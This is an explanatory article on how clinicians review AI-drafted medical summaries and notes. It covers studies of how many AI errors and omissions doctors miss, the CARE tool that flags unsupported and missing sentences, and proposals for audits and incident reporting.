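Hospitals that use AI drafts usually rely on a clinician to read, correct and sign each one, which protects patients only if the clinician notices the errors. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting in a Single Medical Group*, a scribe product occasionally invented or omitted information, but clinicians considered it safe as long as someone examined every note before filing it.

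### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer can find some errors by reading the draft alone, such as a misspelled drug name, an impossible dose or two sentences that conflict, but other errors look reasonable until someone checks the record. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records* describes an AI summary that attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control. A clinician who checked the full record found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the lower dose of metformin, and that the repeat blood sugar test had not yet been done. A later doctor who believed the summary might have added a second drug.

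For the invented pneumonia patient, the draft alone is little help:

| Error | What the draft reveals | What the reviewer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Summary A omits the lung nodule | Nothing | The CT report |
| Summary A omits the apixaban stop | Nothing | The medication chart and the notes about the bleed |
| Summary B adds "repeat CT in 3 months" | A sensible plan | Every note that might contain a follow-up plan |

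Reviewers can fill some of these gaps from memory. A doctor who signs a visit note was at the visit, often earlier the same day. The junior doctor who signs a discharge summary may have joined the team near the end of the stay, so reviewers probably catch more of the problems in visit notes than in discharge summaries.

Checking a whole hospital record takes longer than most doctors have. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for reviewing medical summaries and reports how long clinicians took to check summaries against their sources and correct them. Without the tool, they took 8.4 seconds per source sentence. In one of the paper's collections, hospital stays average 24.5 notes and 358 sentences in total. At that pace, reviewing the summary of an average stay would take about 50 minutes.

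Fluent text makes errors and omissions harder to find. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, warns that drafts read fluently but can contain errors and omissions serious enough to change a patient's treatment. Reviewers may also trust a tool more than they should, a tendency called automation bias. According to a commentary in Medical Economics (2026), Australia's healthcare safety commission has warned doctors about this risk with AI scribes. It adds that physicians change a median of 9% of the words in an AI note and sign nearly one note in seven unchanged. These figures don't prove that the doctors were careless, since a correct note needs no changes.

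### How many errors reviewers catch

To measure what reviewers miss, researchers have to know where the errors are. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted some in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. The study concerns replies to patients' messages rather than summaries. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained a significant error:

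- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, from the PcMED Project, reports that physicians missed about two thirds of the errors on average and that only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without edits. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts had no error. If so, a more accurate model could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

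The last two errors are omissions, because the replies lacked an urgent warning. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so detection rates were between 25% and 35%. Five physicians (25%) caught the missed ketoacidosis. LLM judges detect added content far better than omissions. These physicians showed no such gap, but with only 20 of them and two errors of each kind, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The physicians could also recognize the missing warnings from a short message and their medical knowledge, whereas nobody can infer an omitted lung nodule from a summary about pneumonia.

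A trial in a paediatric emergency department, posted in October 2026, tested reviewers on real patients' discharge documents. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 153 children to a conventional document or one that an open model had drafted. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but how well they corrected the errors depended on the type:

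| Error in the draft | Corrected before signing |
|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 6 of 22 (27%) |

A doctor may notice an unsupported addition because it describes something they don't remember. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because the full term is plausible. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and a reviewer who sees only the full term has no reason to suspect that the original note used an abbreviation.

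The raters judged that none of the remaining discrepancies in the doctors' records would have serious consequences. With 58 AI-assisted cases, that result is compatible with a serious error rate of about 5%. Families understood the two kinds of document about equally well. Yesil gives no count of omissions, so the trial provides no evidence about how often reviewers would have restored a missing nodule.

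In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of the 141 who used AI scribes said they found errors in 10 to 30% of the documentation. Some 41% corrected nearly all of it, while 16% corrected a tenth or less. Because these figures come from the doctors' own reports, they don't include errors the doctors missed.

Editing can also remove useful information. In the Korean emergency study, raters scored physician-edited notes 4.23 out of 5 for completeness and unedited AI drafts 4.34, according to JUCM. The edited notes were still more complete than those the physicians wrote from scratch.

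### How CARE decides what to flag

CARE adds two kinds of flag to a finished summary. Red flags mark summary sentences that the source may not support, and blue flags mark source sentences that look important but seem to be missing from the summary. Bedi and colleagues designed it so that a hospital can choose how much error to tolerate and then calibrate the flags to that limit:

1. GPT-5 labels a set of example documents. It marks each summary sentence as supported or unsupported, and each source sentence as important or not and covered or not. An important sentence that the summary doesn't cover counts as a true omission.
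2. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, grades the same sentences five times each. The averages give scores between 0 and 1 for support, importance and coverage.
3. Calibration compares these scores with GPT-5's labels and sets the cut-offs for flagging.
4. For each new patient, GPT-5-mini grades the sentences and the cut-offs determine the flags.

For unsupported sentences, a document counts as a miss if it contains at least one without a flag. CARE uses a method called conformal risk control, which picks the cut-off with the fewest flags that satisfies

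(misses + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here *n* is the number of calibration documents and α is the chosen limit, 15% in the main tests. Adding 1 counts the next document as a miss, which allows for the small sample. With 100 calibration documents, the cut-off can leave at most 14 misses, because (14 + 1) ÷ (100 + 1) is 14.9%.

For omissions, CARE limits a different quantity:

omission loss = true omissions without a flag ÷ all true omissions in the document

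CARE flags a source sentence only if its importance is high enough and its coverage low enough, so calibration must set two cut-offs together. CARE tries pairs of cut-offs in a fixed order, starting with those that flag the most sentences. A pair passes if a statistical test finds enough evidence that the average loss is at most 15%. Testing stops at the first failure, and CARE uses the pair with the fewest flags among those that passed. The fixed order keeps the chance of wrongly approving any pair to at most 5%. With fewer than 19 calibration documents, no pair can pass, so CARE flags the entire source.

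Setting both cut-offs together matters in practice. When the researchers calibrated only the importance cut-off and then added an uncalibrated coverage filter, the average loss rose to between 19% and 50%.

| Source | Summary sentences flagged | Source sentences flagged | Documents with at least one unflagged omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation transcripts (ACI-Bench) | 13.7% | 29.3% | 11.9% |
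| Findings from chest X-ray reports | 24.4% | 26.4% | 2.6% |
| MIMIC discharge notes without the hospital course | 13.5% | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| All notes from a hospital stay | 22.6% | 65.7% | 93.6% |

CARE kept the average error within the limit on all four sources, but reviewers of full hospital records would have to read about two thirds of the sentences. About a fifth of those repeat text that CARE has already flagged in the same record, so hiding duplicates would save some time.

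### What the guarantee covers

The omission guarantee covers the average loss across documents, with 95% confidence in the calibration, so any one patient's summary may still be unsafe. In a long record with 20 true omissions, CARE could flag 19 and miss only a lung nodule, for a loss of 5%. This is why nearly all the full hospital records still had an unflagged omission even though the average loss was 9.1%.

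The method also counts every omission equally. In the paper's worked example, the two true omissions are a doctor's remark that the patient has no vision problems and some reassurance about earlier operations. Failing to flag either one would count as much as failing to flag the apixaban stop. The method could give more weight to serious errors, but Bedi and colleagues had no clinically validated weights to use.

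The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels. GPT-5 judged importance using a clinician's summary as a guide, so the guarantee may not cover facts the clinician forgot. Two clinicians separately labelled 46 documents to test the flags. CARE had flagged 88% of the sentences they considered unsupported. For consultation notes, however, the omission loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, which is above the limit. There were only 15 such notes, but the gap shows how much the result depends on who defines an omission. A hospital can calibrate CARE on its own clinicians' labels instead.

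The calibration documents must also resemble the ones CARE will later review. When the researchers calibrated on shorter hospital records and tested on longer ones, the share with an unflagged unsupported sentence rose to 17.5%. In a simulation, mistakes that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini have in common raised the share more, to 27.1% for hospital records. The omission cut-offs were more reliable, staying within the limit in 19 of 20 tests on a different kind of document.

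Changing the summarizer also requires new calibration. For consultations, CARE had to flag 13.7% of the sentences in Llama's summaries but 37.8% of those in Gemini 2.5 Pro's to stay within the same limit.

### The study of 75 reviews

To test whether CARE's flags help, Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians review 25 documents each, drawn from the consultations and the MIMIC notes. They randomly assigned 37 reviews to include the flags and 38 to omit them. The clinicians highlighted important source sentences that were missing from the summary, then edited the summary.

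| Share of true omissions | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Flagged by CARE but not highlighted by the clinician | – | 18.7% |
| Total | 50.4% | 79.0% |

The paper's main result is that total detection of omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. This total includes every omission that CARE displayed, even if the clinician didn't read the flag or act on it. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). That figure may understate what they noticed, because some may have seen no need to highlight a sentence that was already flagged.

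Reviews took about the same time with CARE (11.3 minutes) as without it (11.4). Editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points in both groups, according to a GPT-5 check of 70 edited summaries. The flags brought more omissions to the clinicians' attention, but there is no evidence that they made the final summaries more complete.

One reason may be that only 17.7% of the blue flags marked a true omission, or roughly four of the 25 in an average review. The clinicians' own highlights were no better, at 15.2%, which again suggests that their criteria for what mattered differed from GPT-5's.

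Unaided, the clinicians found only half of the omissions, even though their task was to look for them and they spent more than 11 minutes on each document. Individual rates were 70%, 63% and 20%. Doctors who sign drafts during a busy shift may well find fewer. All three clinicians were co-authors of the paper. The flags they used in the aided reviews came from an earlier version of CARE, so the study doesn't show how the calibrated version would perform.

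### Showing the missing facts

A review should start with the facts missing from the draft, since reading the draft won't reveal them. For Summary A, the screen could show "9 mm lung nodule on CT: not in draft" and "apixaban stopped after bleed: not in draft", each with the relevant line of the record. The doctor would add each fact to the draft or give a reason for leaving it out.

CARE's study supports showing such facts, although the edited summaries didn't improve. Requiring a response to each item might help, but the study didn't test this. The list should be much shorter than CARE's. CARE flags 236 sentences in an average hospital record, which would take about half an hour to review at the pace of the study's clinicians. A hospital could limit the list to a few critical categories, such as stopped drugs and allergies.

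The computing cost is small by comparison. Bedi and colleagues estimate $0.08 per document for the MIMIC notes and $0.87 for full hospital records, including the cost of writing the summary. Doctors would still have to look beyond the list, because clinicians in the assisted reviews found 22.3% of the true omissions without a flag.

### Linking claims to the record

Each claim in the draft should link to the passage that supports it. A reviewer could then check the reason for the metformin increase in seconds instead of searching the record. Where the draft expands an abbreviation, the link should show the original next to the expansion. It might be simpler to leave ambiguous abbreviations unexpanded.

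The case for links rests mostly on reasoning like this, because none of these studies tested whether links help reviewers catch more errors. The closest evidence, from the CARE study, is discouraging. Clinicians edited unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not the sentences had a red flag (51% and 58%).

Links also take time to check. At ten seconds per claim, a reviewer needs five minutes for a summary with 30 claims. Hospitals could ask for checks only where errors are most likely or most harmful. Williams and colleagues found inaccuracies and hallucinations most often in the plan, so it makes sense to start there, along with doses and allergies. Links don't help reviewers find omissions, because they only lead to sources for what the summary includes.

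### Keeping the draft and the edits

The hospital should store the original draft alongside the signed version. The emergency researchers could count missed errors because they knew what was in both the drafts and the final documents. A hospital that keeps only the signed text can't tell whether the model or the doctor introduced an error.

Stored edits can also show what a product often gets wrong. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, clinicians often correct names, doses and details of tests. But they also turn paragraphs into lists, move information to other headings and delete repetition, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of safety. Someone has to separate factual corrections from changes in style. A language model could sort the edits first, and a clinician could then check the changes to drugs, diagnoses and plans.

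### Checking a sample of signed notes

Edits show only the errors that clinicians caught. To find the others, a second clinician has to compare some signed notes with the record. Yesil (2026), in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, describes a review of 52 scribe studies in which structured error tracking and harm grading were almost absent from real-world use. The reviewers propose a checklist, REDI-ADS, that includes long-term safety monitoring once a product is in use.

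*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, which reports the UC Davis pilot, offers a usable review form. Physicians recorded accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, and graded each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. They graded AI-generated notes, but the form would also work for rechecking signed ones. In the single-group scribe study, clinicians audited a random selection of their own notes. This is easy to organize, but someone who overlooked an omission once may overlook it again, so a colleague should do the second check.

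The main drawback is the time clinicians need. At 11.4 minutes per note, checking 50 notes takes about nine and a half hours, and checking 300 takes 57 hours. Even if the 50 notes contained no serious error, the true rate could be about 6%, so the larger sample may be worth the time. Notes on long hospital stays would take longer to check. A random sample estimates the overall error rate, and the hospital can add extra notes from riskier groups. In the British survey, 35% of scribe users reported more errors for patients with complex histories, and 38% reported more when several patients or carers were in the room. The hospital should also take a new sample whenever the vendor changes the product.

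### Reporting incidents

A single hospital may see a rare failure only once and take it for an isolated mistake. Hospitals that use the same product can recognize a pattern sooner if they share reports. In August 2026, the American patient-safety organization ECRI extended its reporting network to AI errors, and healthcare providers can use it to report AI-related risks (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

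The network is too new for anyone to know whether it will reduce errors in summaries. Reports also can't provide an error rate, because staff report only what they notice and nobody counts the summaries without problems. Omissions are especially likely to go unreported, since the hospital may never learn that a general practitioner renewed apixaban or that nobody followed up the nodule. Each discharge summary should therefore include instructions for reporting problems to the hospital.

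Each report takes staff time to investigate and write, and the hospital has to remove the patient's identifying details before sharing it. A useful report would include the draft, the signed version, the relevant passage of the record, what happened to the patient, and the product's name and version number (or the date of the draft, if the vendor gives none).
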